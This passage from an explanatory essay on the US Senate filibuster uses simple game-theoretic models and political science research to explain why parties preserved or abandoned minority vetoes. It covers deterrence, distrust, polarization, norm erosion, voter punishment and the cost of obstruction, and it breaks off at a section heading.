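5. Keeping the veto pays if this total is zero or less. Rearranged, the condition is that *l* / *g* is at least [1 − *d*(1 − *p*)] / [*d*(1 − *p*)].

The table gives the required ratio for *d* = 0.9.

| Party's chance of holding the majority (*p*) | *d*(1 − *p*) | Smallest *l* / *g* at which keeping the veto pays |
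|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 | 21 |

A party with even odds of winning will keep the veto if the loss from being out of power without it is at least 22 percent larger than the gain from governing without it. For a party that expects to govern 70 percent of the time, the loss must be 2.7 times the gain, and for one that is nearly sure of staying in power, 21 times. Its rival, with a 30 percent chance, would keep the veto even if the loss were much smaller than the gain. Whether the veto survives therefore depends mostly on the party that expects to win.

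Even odds alone don't make both parties hold back. If abolition only transferred benefits from one party to the other, *l* would equal *g*, and two evenly matched parties would each abolish the veto at the first opportunity. Changing *p* doesn't help, because any change that makes one party more cautious makes the other less so. Both parties will hold back only if abolition also does some damage that nobody gains from. Mitch McConnell, the former Republican leader, warned of such damage when he said that laws would become "so brittle and reversible" without the legislative filibuster (quoted in Judd and Rothenberg 2024, *The Waning and Stability of the Filibuster*). If each new majority repeals the last one's laws, businesses and agencies can't plan, whichever party is in power.

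Restraint also depends on patience. Bet On It's *Filibuster and Forever* finds the deterrence story strange because politicians usually seem to have very short time horizons. The model supports that concern. If *l* is 1.5 times *g* and the parties have even odds, restraint is worthwhile only when *d* is at least 0.8. With two-year periods, that means discounting the future by no more than about 11 percent a year. At *d* = 0.5, the loss would have to be at least three times the gain. A senator who worries mainly about the next primary could easily be less patient than the model requires.

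The minority may also be able to retaliate immediately. Brookings' *This Battle Isn't New*, written while Bill Frist's nuclear option was only a threat, pointed out that if Republicans abolished the filibuster for judges alone, Democrats could still filibuster any other debatable measure. Suppose this "massive retaliation" sets the majority back by as much as it gains from one period without the veto. With even odds and *d* = 0.9, the required ratio of loss to gain falls from 1.22 to 1. The threat of immediate retaliation works best against partial abolition, because a majority that abolished every filibuster at once would leave the minority with little more than delay.

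*Institutions and Political Restraint* (2023), which uses a more elaborate model with an infinite series of elections, finds that political cooperation can be easier to sustain with fewer checks and balances, provided the norms are strict enough. One possible reason, based on the simple model, is that other checks, such as the House and the president's veto, limit what a rival majority can do and so reduce *l*, the quantity that deters a party from abolishing the filibuster.

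### How distrust makes it pay to strike first

So far, each party has assumed that the veto will survive if that party holds back. Now let *g* = 1, *l* = 1.5, *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.9. Since *l* is more than 1.22, restraint should be the better choice, and it is. Abolishing the veto is worth 1 + 9 × (0.5 − 0.75), or −1.25, while lasting mutual restraint is worth 0.

If the party is certain that its rival will abolish the veto at the first chance, it can no longer have lasting restraint. It has to compare abolishing now with waiting for the rival to do it:

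1. When the rival abolishes the veto, the party loses 1.5 in that period. The later periods are worth 9 × (0.5 − 0.75), or −2.25, so the total is −3.75.
2. Call the value of waiting *W*. Nothing happens today. In the next period, the party has an even chance of keeping the majority, which puts it back where it started, and an even chance of losing it, which brings the −3.75.
3. So *W* = 0.9 × [0.5 × *W* + 0.5 × (−3.75)], which simplifies to 0.55 × *W* = −1.6875.
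4. *W* is therefore about −3.07.

Waiting is much worse for the party than abolishing the veto now, which yields −1.25, so its best move is to abolish the veto even though it would rather keep it.

Certainty is an extreme assumption. Let *q* be the chance that the rival abolishes the veto each time it holds the majority. If the rival doesn't, the party faces the same prospects as before, so the equation becomes:

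*W* = 0.9 × [0.5 × *W* + 0.5 × (*q* × (−3.75) + (1 − *q*) × *W*)]

Solving it gives *W* = −1.6875 × *q* / (0.1 + 0.45 × *q*). The party is indifferent when *W* = −1.25, at *q* = 1/9, or about 11 percent.

| Chance that the rival abolishes each time it holds the majority | Value of waiting | Value of abolishing now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −1.25 | Wait |
| 5% | −0.69 | −1.25 | Wait |
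| 11% | About −1.25 | −1.25 | Either |
| 25% | −1.99 | −1.25 | Abolish |
| 50% | −2.60 | −1.25 | Abolish |
| 100% | −3.07 | −1.25 | Abolish |

A party deciding whether to give up something valuable faces the 11 percent risk again every time its rival takes power. Over ten periods, a party that keeps waiting has about a 44 percent chance of seeing its rival abolish the veto.

The 11 percent figure depends heavily on the stakes and is not an estimate for the real Senate. If *l* is 1.25, barely enough to make restraint worthwhile, the switch comes at a chance of about 1 percent. If *l* is 3, it comes at 44 percent. The more rivals stand to lose from abolition, the more suspicion they can tolerate.

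The rival is making the same calculation. Each party does better by holding back if it expects the other to hold back, and by abolishing the veto first if it expects the other to abolish it. Two parties with the same interests can therefore end up in either situation, depending only on what they believe about each other. If both expect abolition, each party's behavior confirms the other's fears.

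This is also why a threat to retaliate can fail. R Street Institute's *Will Democrats Really Nuke the Filibuster—and What Happens If They Do?* reports that McConnell, as minority leader, threatened that if Democrats used the nuclear option, a later Republican majority could use it to pass priorities that Democrats opposed. R Street thinks Republicans' past behavior may have undermined the threat, because they did not retaliate after 2013 and used the nuclear option themselves in 2017 and 2019. McConnell needed Democrats to believe both that Republicans would exploit abolition and that they would keep the filibuster if Democrats kept it. A record of using the nuclear option supports the first belief but undermines the second.

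Experimental evidence supports the role of distrust, though it concerns voters. Braley, Lenz, Adjodah and colleagues surveyed 1,973 people and found that American partisans were more willing to subvert democratic norms the more they believed their opponents would. In two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, they told partisans that the other side was more committed to those norms than they thought. The participants then became more committed themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who break norms. Senators know their opponents far better than voters do, so they may have fewer mistaken fears to correct.

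### When blocking is worth the risk

The minority must decide whether to block a bill or a nominee. Blocking gains it *b*, unless the majority responds by abolishing the veto, which happens with probability *a*. In that case the minority gains nothing and loses *F*, the veto's future value to it.

1. Blocking is worth (1 − *a*) × *b* − *a* × *F*.
2. This is positive if *b* is greater than *a* × (*b* + *F*).
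3. So blocking pays if *a* is below *b* / (*b* + *F*).

In the distrust example, a party whose rival abolished the veto was 3.75 worse off, so *F* is 3.75. If blocking one bill gains the minority 1, it should block the bill only when the chance of abolition is below 1 / 4.75, or about 21 percent. With *F* at 1, it can accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

If *F* is zero, the minority has no reason to hold back. It gains from blocking unless abolition is certain, and loses nothing even if it is. *F* can be zero because the minority never expects to need the veto again, or because it expects the majority to abolish the veto whenever it gets in the way, so that saving it now would bring no benefit later.

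Democrats were in roughly that position before they filibustered Neil Gorsuch in 2017, because Republicans had the votes to abolish the veto and would not promise to keep it. If Democrats put the chance of abolition at 95 percent, filibustering would make sense only if keeping the veto for future use was worth less to them than about a nineteenth of what they would gain by stopping Gorsuch.

That condition is hard to meet, because a later nominee might have been less popular with Republican moderates, or the Republican majority might have been smaller. If Democrats saw just a 10 percent chance of blocking an equally important nominee one period later, *F* would be 0.09 times *b*, above the limit of about 0.05. On these assumptions, they should have saved the filibuster. Democrats could answer that a majority willing to abolish it for Gorsuch would do the same for any later nominee, but they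 would have had to be very sure of that.

The calculation changes if fighting has value even when the minority loses. In *The Reputation Politics of the Filibuster*, Gibbs models a majority and an opposition that each want to impress their own core primary voters. Those voters can't directly see what a party cares about most, but filibusters are burdensome, so a party can credibly show that an issue matters to it by mounting one. The majority has similar incentives. LSE's *Senators use obstructions like the filibuster to signal policy priorities* (2024), an article about this research, explains that the majority may provoke a filibuster so that it can use cloture to signal its own priorities.

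Gibbs's model is about bargaining over policy, but the motive of sending voters a message fits the Gorsuch fight, given the pressure on Democrats from liberal groups. If the fight itself was worth 0.3 times as much to Democrats as stopping Gorsuch, then at a 95 percent chance of abolition, blocking would make sense as long as *F* was below about 0.37 times *b*, even though it would probably fail to keep him off the Court.

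### Unequal opportunities to retaliate

Political scientists have developed the logic of deterrence much further for elections. *Democracy by Deterrence*, by Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, presents a formal model in which political parties are tempted to tilt electoral rules in their own favor. The model covers gerrymandering and restrictions on voting, which parties can often use legally, but not the filibuster.

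In the model, parties obey the constitution, so nobody stages a coup or cancels an election. But constitutions leave gaps that a party in office can exploit. The law limits how far each party can go, and so determines what each can expect if mutual restraint collapses. This connects formal rules to informal norms, because a party considering an aggressive gerrymander has to ask how much damage the other party could legally do in return.

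If the legal limits are about the same for both parties, each can credibly threaten to punish the other, and both hold back. If the limits become unequal enough, the party with more room to maneuver has less to fear, and deterrence breaks down. In the United States, no law sets a separate limit for each party. Helmke and colleagues argue that the inequality arises from a combination of two conditions:

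- **Some groups are more exposed to legal manipulation than others.** A legislature can't openly target voters by race, for example, but it can require photo identification or bar people with felony convictions from voting, which affects minority and poorer voters more.
- **Those groups vote heavily for one party.** This is partisan sorting. Without it, the same restrictions would cost both parties votes, and neither would gain much from them.

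In the University of Rochester article *Why don't all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?*, Kroeger says that Republicans currently have more legal scope for such tactics because they get disproportionate support from white voters. If race were not so closely tied to party, she adds, Republicans would gain less from these tactics and deterrence would work better.

Gerrymandering works similarly. Democratic voters are concentrated in cities, so Republican mapmakers can pack them into a few districts that Democrats win by huge margins. Republican voters are more spread out, which makes it harder for Democrats to do the same to them. *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies* (Helmke and Paine 2022) points out that congressional maps were largely neutral between the parties from the 1970s to the 2000s. After the 2010 census, Republican legislatures drew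 aggressively partisan maps.

The numbers from the filibuster model can show the effect of unequal limits. Suppose each party gains 1 when it exploits the rules and loses 1.5 when its rival does, with even odds and *d* = 0.9. Both parties hold back. Now suppose Party B can do only half as much, so that when it exploits the rules, it gains 0.5 and Party A loses 0.75.

| | Gain when it exploits the rules | Loss when its rival does | Loss / gain | Value of ending restraint | Choice |
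|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Party A** | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | +2.13 | Ends restraint |
| **Party B** | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | −4 | Would prefer restraint |

Party B wants restraint more than ever but can't sustain it alone. Helmke and Paine make the general point that forbearance requires both parties to cooperate, so either one can start hardball by defecting.

Deterrence is also more fragile for electoral rules than for the filibuster. A successful gerrymander directly raises a party's chance of winning the next election, *p*, and so makes retaliation less likely, while abolishing the filibuster doesn't directly change who wins. In the illustrative model, a party that raised *p* from 50 to 70 percent would be deterred only by a loss more than twice as large.

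To support their argument, Helmke and colleagues combined and extended state-level data on gerrymandering and voting rights, and found that legal opportunities and party strategies had both diverged in recent decades. They don't try to rule out other explanations. California's response to the Texas map of 2025 has since shown that Democrats can sometimes retaliate against Republican gerrymanders, though the University of Rochester's article describes them as largely powerless to do so. Texas went ahead with its map despite the prospect of a response.

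The filibuster gives the parties equal legal opportunities because the same thresholds apply to both. Helmke and Paine classify it as a rule that limits what a majority can do once in power, rather than one that affects who wins. They argue that rules protecting whichever party is out of power help stabilize democracy as long as both parties are uncertain about future elections. Abolishing the filibuster may still benefit one party more if it has more bills waiting to pass, but that difference comes from the parties' goals rather than their legal opportunities.

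### Belief, party divisions and the public

Deterrence models leave out senators who hold back because they believe in the norm. A model can easily include them by further reducing the value of abolishing the veto for senators who think abolition is wrong. Such a senator may refuse to abolish the veto even when the party would gain from abolition.

If only fear of retaliation keeps senators from filibustering, those about to retire should filibuster more, because they have no future in the Senate to protect. Marvin Overby and Lauren Bell tested this in *Rational behavior or the norm of cooperation?*, using data from 1975 to 1993 and controlling for other factors. They found "only limited support for a narrowly rational model", as quoted in Good Authority, which suggests that habits of deference and cooperation helped restrain senators in those years. However, their data end a decade before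 the filibuster of Miguel Estrada, and retiring senators may also hold back out of loyalty to colleagues who are staying.

The models also treat each party as a single player, but a few majority senators can save the filibuster, and they may do so for reasons other than fear of the other party. *Anticipating the Consequences of Filibuster Reforms* (Fong 2023) uses a hypothetical vote on raising the minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to explain a model by Krehbiel and Krehbiel.

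| Faction | Senators | Preferred minimum wage | Highest they would accept over $7.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme liberals, including the majority leader | 40 | $15 | $15 or more |
| Moderate liberals | 15 | $11 | $12 |
| Moderate conservatives | 15 | $10 | $11 |
| Extreme conservatives | 30 | None | No increase |

The majority leader controls which proposals reach the floor. Without a filibuster, the leader needs only a simple majority and proposes $12. The moderate liberals think this is too high but prefer it to $7.25, so it passes with 55 votes. With a filibuster, the leader needs 60 votes and has to win over the moderate conservatives, so the leader proposes $11, which passes with 70. The filibuster therefore gets the moderate liberals the amount they wanted.

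The moderate liberals in this example keep the veto to protect themselves from their own leader. No one is considering the next election or what conservatives might do in power. The result depends on having enough moderate conservatives. If there were only two moderate conservatives and 43 extreme ones, the filibuster would prevent any increase, and all the liberals would be better off without it.

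If deterrence preserves the filibuster, support for it should weaken when a party becomes confident of staying in power. If moderates keep it to protect themselves from their leaders, their support should depend on how far their positions are from the leader's and whether they can find partners in the other party. A senator may have both motives.

Divisions inside a party can also restrain presidents. In *The Weight of Precedent*, Goldstein and Schumock (2024) model a political executive accountable to their own party, and find that the survival of informal norms depends partly on this accountability and on differences in patience.

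The illustrative model also omits bargaining. The Gang of Fourteen preserved the judicial filibuster in 2005 by trading promises, but the model allows only a choice between "abolish" and "wait". In *On Parliamentary War*, Wallner treats procedural change as a bargaining problem to explain why majorities have tolerated the filibuster even when it defeated their agendas, and why Democrats abolished it for most nominees in 2013.

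Finally, a two-party model leaves out the public. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, argues that forbearance also protects democracy by preserving trust among citizens. In his account, leaders obey the basic rules partly because they fear mass resistance, but people will resist only if they expect enough others to join them. Suppose a majority leader repeals the filibuster through a legitimate but disputed maneuver. Some citizens think it breaks the rules, see their neighbors accept it, and conclude that those neighbors care more about winning than about democracy. They are then less likely to count on those neighbors to resist when a leader does something much worse.

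That harm falls on everyone and doesn't appear in either party's *g* or *l*. It also depends on the dispute over legitimacy, and Ingham sees no reason to expect any damage to democratic stability if all senators agreed to abolish the filibuster. He allows that even a disputed repeal might strengthen democracy on balance, if it ended the gridlock that feeds antidemocratic populism. His mechanism is a conjecture, and he proposes survey experiments to test whether people who watch their fellow citizens accept one abuse of power come to doubt that their fellow citizens would resist the next.

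## Why polarization undoes restraint

Polarization means that parties grow more distant and hostile while their own members increasingly agree with each other. Both parties have moved away from the center since the 1970s, but Republicans have moved more, according to research summarized in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball*. The Senate lost much of its restraint in the same decades, but the timing doesn't show how one led to the other. Scholars have proposed at least five mechanisms, two of which could just as easily have protected the veto.

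### Higher stakes for both sides

When the parties want similar things, a party that loses a vote gives up little. As they move apart, each party gains more by passing its own program and loses more when its rival's program passes. Levitsky and Ziblatt, quoted in LitCharts' *Constitutional Hardball Quotes in How Democracies Die*, argue that politicians will be tempted to abandon forbearance once "the perceived cost of losing is sufficiently high".

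But the veto also becomes more valuable to whichever party is in the minority. In the deterrence model, with even odds and a discount factor of 0.9, a majority keeps the veto if its loss under an unchecked rival is at least 1.22 times its gain from governing unchecked. If the two parties want to move policy the same distance in opposite directions, and each values every unit of movement equally, doubling the distance doubles both the gain and the loss, so their ratio doesn't change.

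The distance between the parties matters if abolishing the veto also does a fixed amount of damage to both, for example because laws keep changing. The table assumes damage of 0.2 in each period without the veto.

| Distance each party wants to move policy | Gain from governing without the veto | Loss when the rival does | Loss / gain | Majority's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Keeps the veto |
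| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.22 | Either |
| 4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 1.11 | Abolishes the veto |

Parties that are close together keep the veto because the shared damage from ending it is large compared with what they are fighting over, while parties that are far apart can ignore that damage. A senator's reluctance to break a norm also matters less as the stakes rise, if it stays constant. However, the damage might grow too, since laws would swing further each time the majority changed. If the damage grew in proportion to the distance between the parties, the ratio between them would stay at 1.5 and the veto would survive any amount of polarization.

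The experimental evidence covers only the temptation to abolish checks. In *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?*, Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2020) had laboratory subjects choose between two decision rules, one resembling a government with checks and balances and the other a government without them. Subjects were more likely to weaken the checks when there was gridlock. Unlike senators, they didn't have to worry about rivals holding power in later years, so the result is only weak evidence of how senators weigh that worry against the temptation.

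The D.C. Circuit's regulatory cases raise the stakes of its appointments, which helps explain why the parties fought over the court in both 2003 and 2013. But high stakes don't explain why the Senate backed away from the nuclear option in 2005 and used it in 2013.

### Fewer senators who can broker or refuse

When the parties overlap, some senators agree with the other side often enough to bargain with it, and their own leaders can't count on their votes. As conservatives leave the Democratic Party and liberals leave the Republican Party, such senators become rare. A majority leader can then find the votes for a rule change within their own party. *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* quotes the political scientist James Campbell's judgment that moderate Republicans in Congress have faced "virtual extinction", while moderate Democrats have also become fewer.

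The three confrontations over nominations fit this account well. The vice president would have broken a tie for the majority each time, so the number of defectors needed to save the veto is easy to calculate.

| Confrontation | Seats held by the majority | Defectors needed to save the veto | Majority senators who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | 55 | 6 | 7 |
| November 2013 | 55 | 6 | 3 |
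| April 2017 | 52 | 3 | 0 |

Turnover can't be the whole explanation, though. The three signers of the 2005 bargain who were still in the Senate in 2017 all voted for the rule change. Either their views had changed, or the pressure on them had, or they thought Democrats had already ended the bargain.

A sorted party can also contain enough holdouts to preserve the filibuster. The Republicans who resisted President Trump's demand to end the legislative filibuster in 2026 belonged to a party with few moderates left. The political scientist Gregory Wawro similarly told Greene that members of the incoming Democratic majority won't all "vote in lockstep".

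### Close contests for the majority

Democrats controlled the Senate without interruption from 1955 to 1981. Control then changed hands in 1981, 1987, 1995, 2001, 2003, 2007, 2015, 2021 and 2025, and it will again in January 2027.

The political scientist Frances Lee argues in *Insecure Majorities* (2016) that this competition changed what a minority party wants. A party with no hope of a majority does best by cooperating, which gives it some influence over bills. A party that could win the next election does better to deny the majority any achievements and emphasize the differences between the parties. *Hardball Republic* (2020) likewise describes parties that have alternated in power with increasingly narrow majorities since the 1980s and given up compromise for openly partisan tactics.

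Close competition for control of the Senate can weaken one kind of restraint while strengthening another. The minority has more reason to block, but a majority that may soon lose control also has more reason to keep the minority's veto. Close competition should therefore produce many filibusters and few rule changes.

The first half of that prediction fits the filibusters of 2003 to 2013, which both parties used when they were in the minority. The second half fits badly, because Democrats lowered the threshold for most nominees in November 2013 and lost the Senate at the next election, and Republicans with only 52 seats removed the last exception in 2017. An insecure majority may instead decide to take what it can before it loses power, but insecurity could then explain either keeping the threshold or lowering it. The timing also fits poorly, since close competition began more than twenty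 years before the filibuster of Miguel Estrada.

### Primaries, donors and activists

Senators have reason to please the people who can end their careers. *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* cites Alan Abramowitz's finding that fewer senators now represent states that both parties can win. Senators from safe states mainly risk losing a primary, where the most influential voters and donors often prefer combative candidates. In a 2010 poll, a clear majority of Republicans favored politicians who "stand firm", while a large majority of Democrats favored those who compromise.

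Party officials once gave norms some protection. Whittington recalls in *The Role of Norms in Our Constitutional Order* that Republican leaders blocked talk of a third term for President Ulysses Grant. Such gatekeepers have since lost influence to outside groups with their own donors and volunteers. If nobody inside the party will enforce a norm, it depends on politicians' self-restraint or on voters.

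Senator John Cornyn's primary in Texas shows how strong the pressure can be. Cornyn had defended the filibuster for years, and in 2022 he said abolishing it would amount to breaking the Senate. In March 2026 he faced a runoff against Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, who offered to consider withdrawing if Senate Republicans scrapped the filibuster and passed the Save America Act. Within about a week, Cornyn backed whatever rule changes the bill needed (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

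Cornyn said Democrats had changed his mind. He argued that they had already dealt the filibuster "a fatal blow" and that the rules had worked "before moderate Democrats went extinct". Paxton claimed credit for the change, and Cornyn compared him to a rooster who thinks his crowing makes the sun rise. Trump told NBC that he appreciated the new position but didn't know whether it had won him over, according to The Texas Tribune. In May he endorsed Paxton, even though Cornyn had changed his position and, according to the Tribune, had voted with Trump 99 percent of the time.

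Experiments suggest that restraint can also lose politicians support among voters. *Electoral Dynamics of Constitutional Hardball*, a preprint from December 2025, finds that party leaders can reduce their supporters' enthusiasm for hardball by speaking against it. But when politicians forgo hardball and compromise with the other party, their own voters seem to penalize them and become less likely to vote or help. Voters on the other side don't make up for the loss, and if anything become more active against the compromiser.

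This mechanism does not easily explain the Democrats' actions. Fishkin and Pozen think the pressure was much stronger on Republicans, yet Democrats began the filibusters of 2003 and changed the rules in 2013. It better explains the Gorsuch filibuster, because liberal groups were demanding one.

The written statements on the filibuster that Roll Call described in 2026 may have helped some senators resist Trump, because a written promise is harder to back out of.

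### Expecting the worst

Hostility can undermine restraint even if a party's goals stay the same. People who despise their rivals expect them to behave badly, and in the deterrence model, even a modest suspicion that the rival will abolish the veto can make abolishing it first the better choice.

The survey experiments by Braley and colleagues support the link between expectations and conduct, but it is less clear that hostility produces those expectations. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood changed how warmly people felt toward the other party and found no resulting change in their support for democratic norms. In *Public Tolerance for Anti-Democratic Behavior*, Lupu, Rau and Zechmeister (2025) cite that work among several studies that cast doubt on the usual emphasis on partisanship.

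A senator may also expect the worst because the other party has said what it plans to do. Cornyn could point out that many Democrats had voted to change the filibuster when they had the majority, and that centrists in their party had stopped them. That record gave him a reasonable basis for expecting the worst, whatever he felt about Democrats.

Between 2003 and 2017, mistrust is a better explanation for the failed negotiations than for the rule changes. In 2017 some Democrats discussed letting Gorsuch through if Republicans would protect the filibuster for the next vacancy, but informal talks between the parties ended without agreement. Such a deal would have required Democrats to trust the Republicans' promise. The majorities that changed the rules mostly gave other reasons. Harry Reid complained about obstruction that had already happened, and Mitch McConnell said that both parties' nominees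 should face the same standard.

### How norms wear away

All five mechanisms concern motives. Chafetz and Pozen (2018), in *How Constitutional Norms Break Down*, ask what happens to the norm itself, and describe three ways in which it can lose its force:

- **Destruction.** Someone openly defies or rejects the norm, and it ceases to exist, at least for a while. Franklin Roosevelt did this to the two-term limit.
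- **Decomposition.** People keep claiming to follow the norm while interpreting it in ways that gradually drain it of force. No one ever decides to abandon it.
- **Displacement.** Law takes the norm's place, as the Twenty-Second Amendment did with the two-term limit. This often happens because lawmakers fear that an unwritten rule is no longer enough.

Most cases fall on a continuum between destruction and decomposition. Even the two-term limit had become unclear before Roosevelt broke it, as people argued about how it applied to nonconsecutive and partial terms.

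Chafetz and Pozen think clear cases of norm destruction are rare because being seen to break a norm hurts politicians. They therefore describe whatever they do as consistent with past practice, while their opponents call it unprecedented. Usually no court can settle the matter, so both descriptions may be plausible.

Arguments over a norm can concern what it forbids, whom it binds, or when it allows exceptions. The filibuster is an example of the first kind. For most of the Senate's history it was a last resort. By the early 2000s it had become routine, yet senators of both parties still condemned its "excessive" use. A long series of individual decisions had changed what counted as excessive. The 2005 bargain led to the third kind of argument, over what counted as "extraordinary circumstances".

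Chafetz and Pozen argue that gradually reinterpreting a norm is often worse than openly defying it. Open defiance attracts attention, and the person responsible has to justify it. Journalists, voters, courts and other politicians can then respond, and may turn the norm into law. A politician who claims to be following the norm faces much less scrutiny, so the change can go a long way before anyone organizes against it.

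They say this argument assumes working elections, a strong press and power spread among several institutions. Open defiance can succeed, especially if polarization or partisan media weaken the response. It can also encourage the same politicians to reinterpret other norms. And if people stopped worrying about open defiance because they expected a backlash, the backlash might not happen.

The Senate offers mixed support for this argument. The routine use of filibusters drew far less attention than the rule changes did, although it did more to make 60 votes the normal requirement for passing a bill. But publicity didn't get the open break reversed. Reid's 2013 rule change was about as visible as a procedural vote can be, and McConnell denounced it but later extended it. No outside institution could reverse the change, and Republicans had more to gain by using the precedent than by undoing it.

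### Seeds of doubt

Ambiguous acts are also central to the argument by Ingham that lost restraint erodes trust among citizens. His "seeds of doubt" theory concerns acts of uncertain legitimacy, meaning acts that are within the rules although this isn't widely understood. An act is clearly legitimate, in his sense, when almost everyone who knows about it is confident that it follows the rules, and is also confident that almost everyone else thinks so. The refusal to consider Merrick Garland illustrates the theory:

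1. Senate Republicans broke no written rule. They may not have broken an unwritten one either, if Democrats had already ended the expectation of timely hearings by blocking lower-court nominees. Many people disagreed.
2. Some citizens accepted the refusal and others protested. Both reactions could be sincere.
3. People who cared only about their own party's success would have reacted in the same two ways, so observers couldn't tell principle from partisanship.
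4. Citizens on each side therefore lowered their estimate of how many people on the other side would put fair rules above winning.
5. With less hope of company, fewer people will resist a clear abuse later.

If McConnell had held hearings instead, almost nobody would have thought that he was violating the Constitution, and no such doubts would have followed.

Polarization makes this worse because it leads more people to tolerate abuses by their own party and makes those who would still resist fear that they will be alone. Even if everyone in a country were committed to democracy, people could still misjudge one another's intentions. Aspiring autocrats, however, have a reason to seek out acts whose legitimacy is doubtful, because such acts divide their potential opponents.

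One weakness is that most citizens know very little about Senate procedure. Ingham replies that they can judge an act by whether the other party calls it improper. Hardly any Republicans in office questioned the process Democrats used to pass the Inflation Reduction Act, a climate and health law, so an ordinary observer could assume that the process was proper. But a party could then make almost any act look doubtful by denouncing it, and whether an official had shown forbearance would depend partly on how strongly opponents objected.

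The assumption that people are more willing to resist when they expect others to join them may also not hold. Ingham acknowledges this and cites a study of protests in Hong Kong, in which people became less likely to take part after learning that turnout would be higher than they had expected.

Restraint can conflict with accountability too. Ingham imagines a prosecutor deciding whether to charge a politician who may have tried to subvert an election. Charges will convince many of the politician's supporters that the prosecution is partisan, but declining to bring them may encourage others to try the same thing. He calls this the Democrat's Dilemma, and his theory doesn't resolve it.

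The theory is about what lost restraint does to a country, so it might explain why the fight over Garland left so much bitterness, but not why senators started filibustering judges in 2003.

### Whether voters punish their own party

Voters could restore restraint if they punished politicians who abandoned it. In 2020 Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik published an experiment in which a representative sample of Americans chose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom had taken undemocratic positions. They concluded that "only a small fraction of Americans prioritize democratic principles" when they vote.

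*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) reports that candidates in experiments of this kind lose an estimated 12 percentage points of the vote overall for taking an undemocratic position. The loss falls to about 3.5 points in the scenarios most like real elections, where the candidates come from different parties and hold their parties' usual positions. That could decide a close race, but a senator with a safe seat could lose that much and still win.

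Lupu and colleagues tested whether voters excuse hardball when the other side did it first. In July 2023 they asked 1,500 Americans about unnamed politicians who redrew districts for partisan gain, added friendly judges to the courts, or ignored court rulings. For each scenario, a random half of respondents also learned that the other party had previously gerrymandered or packed the courts. The table shows how many then called the response at least somewhat justified or democratic.

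| Action | Justified, with no earlier offense mentioned | Justified, after the other party's offense | Democratic, with no earlier offense mentioned | Democratic, after the other party's offense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerrymandering | 24% | 37% | 29% | 36% |
| Court packing | 31% | 38% | 36% | 40% |
| Ignoring court rulings | 24% | 32% | 31% | 34% |

Although most respondents still didn't consider the actions justified, retaliation made every one seem more acceptable and even more democratic. This gives politicians a good reason to insist that the other party broke the norm first.

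The results also complicate the argument that polarization is to blame, because a belief in returning like for like seems to be enough to make people excuse hardball, even without party loyalty. Independents became 13 percentage points more likely to call court packing justified when they learned of an earlier offense, while partisans showed no significant change. Independents had started out more critical, so the gap between the two groups narrowed. In a separate survey of 15 Latin American countries, many with few committed partisans, between 28 and 60 percent of respondents accepted politicians acting "at the margin of the law" if the other side did so.

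Other research is similarly mixed. PsyPost describes a study in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* that found both Democrats and Republicans justifying undemocratic actions that helped their own party. By contrast, Northwestern University (2025) reports an experiment in which respondents disapproved of a governor retaliating against a company that had criticized him, even when he belonged to their own party. Researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in February and April 2024, who read mock newspaper reports about the governor's response to the company.

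One possible reason for the difference is that the governor was punishing a company for speaking, while the politicians in Lupu and colleagues' scenarios could claim to be answering a rival's offense. Senate moves look much more like what those politicians did. They are also harder to follow than a gerrymander or a defied court order, so the penalty for changing a cloture threshold is probably smaller than any of these experiments found.

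Voters may even make it harder for politicians to police one another. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* models a public that punishes norm-breaking only weakly and dislikes open confrontation. A senator facing such a public would lose support for confronting a norm-breaker.

### Was obstruction once just costlier?

Every explanation so far assumes that senators used to hold back. They may simply have found obstruction too much trouble.

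For Whittington, a regular practice is a norm only if the people involved think it gives them a reason to act and that a breach deserves blame. Recent presidents have mostly chosen Supreme Court justices who had been judges and had attended Harvard or Yale, but nobody would accuse a president of abusing power by choosing someone else. Major laws in the mid-twentieth century usually passed with votes from both parties, but the parties' preferences overlapped and sponsors often needed votes from the other side to overcome a filibuster or a presidential veto, so the pattern doesn't show that senators thought a party-line law would be shameful.

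Political scientists, including Gregory Koger in *Filibustering* (2010), have studied how obstruction became less demanding for senators. A traditional filibuster required them to hold the floor for hours or days while all other business stopped. Strom Thurmond spoke for more than 24 hours against a civil rights bill in 1957, but the bill passed. In the early 1970s Senate leaders began to set a filibustered bill aside and turn to other work. This kept the Senate running, but it also meant that the minority no longer had to exhaust itself or take the blame for a standstill. From 1975 the cloture threshold was a share of all sitting senators, so opponents no longer had to turn up for the vote.

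This account explains much of the growth in legislative filibusters without assuming any change in senators' morals. Once blocking a bill took little more than a signal, an organized minority could do it routinely. The same change made the filibuster more useful to polarized parties, so the two explanations can reinforce each other.

The effort a filibuster takes explains restraint over judges much less well. Blocking a nominee took about as little effort in 1976 as in 2003, but for 28 years no minority used the filibuster to defeat a judge who had majority support, not even Clarence Thomas, whom 48 senators opposed. The senators who voted to end debate on judges they opposed would have spent no more effort voting to continue it.

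In defense of the cost theory, filibustering lower-court nominees may also have had less benefit, since opponents could often stop them quietly in committee. But that doesn't explain the restraint over Thomas, whose nomination had already reached the floor. The bargain of 2005 also meets part of Whittington's test. Its clause about extraordinary circumstances suggests the signers thought filibustering a judge needed a special justification. They had strategic reasons to say so, but they wouldn't have needed the clause just because filibusters were tiring.

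## Why the filibuster on legislation outlived the one on nominations

On September 11, 2025, all 53 Republican senators voted to weaken the minority's power to delay nominees. Seven weeks later President Trump told them to end the filibuster on legislation too, but they didn't have the votes. Senators could make either change with a simple majority, using the same procedure. The parties were as polarized in October as in September, so polarization can't explain why these senators made one change and refused the other.

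### Nominations after 2017

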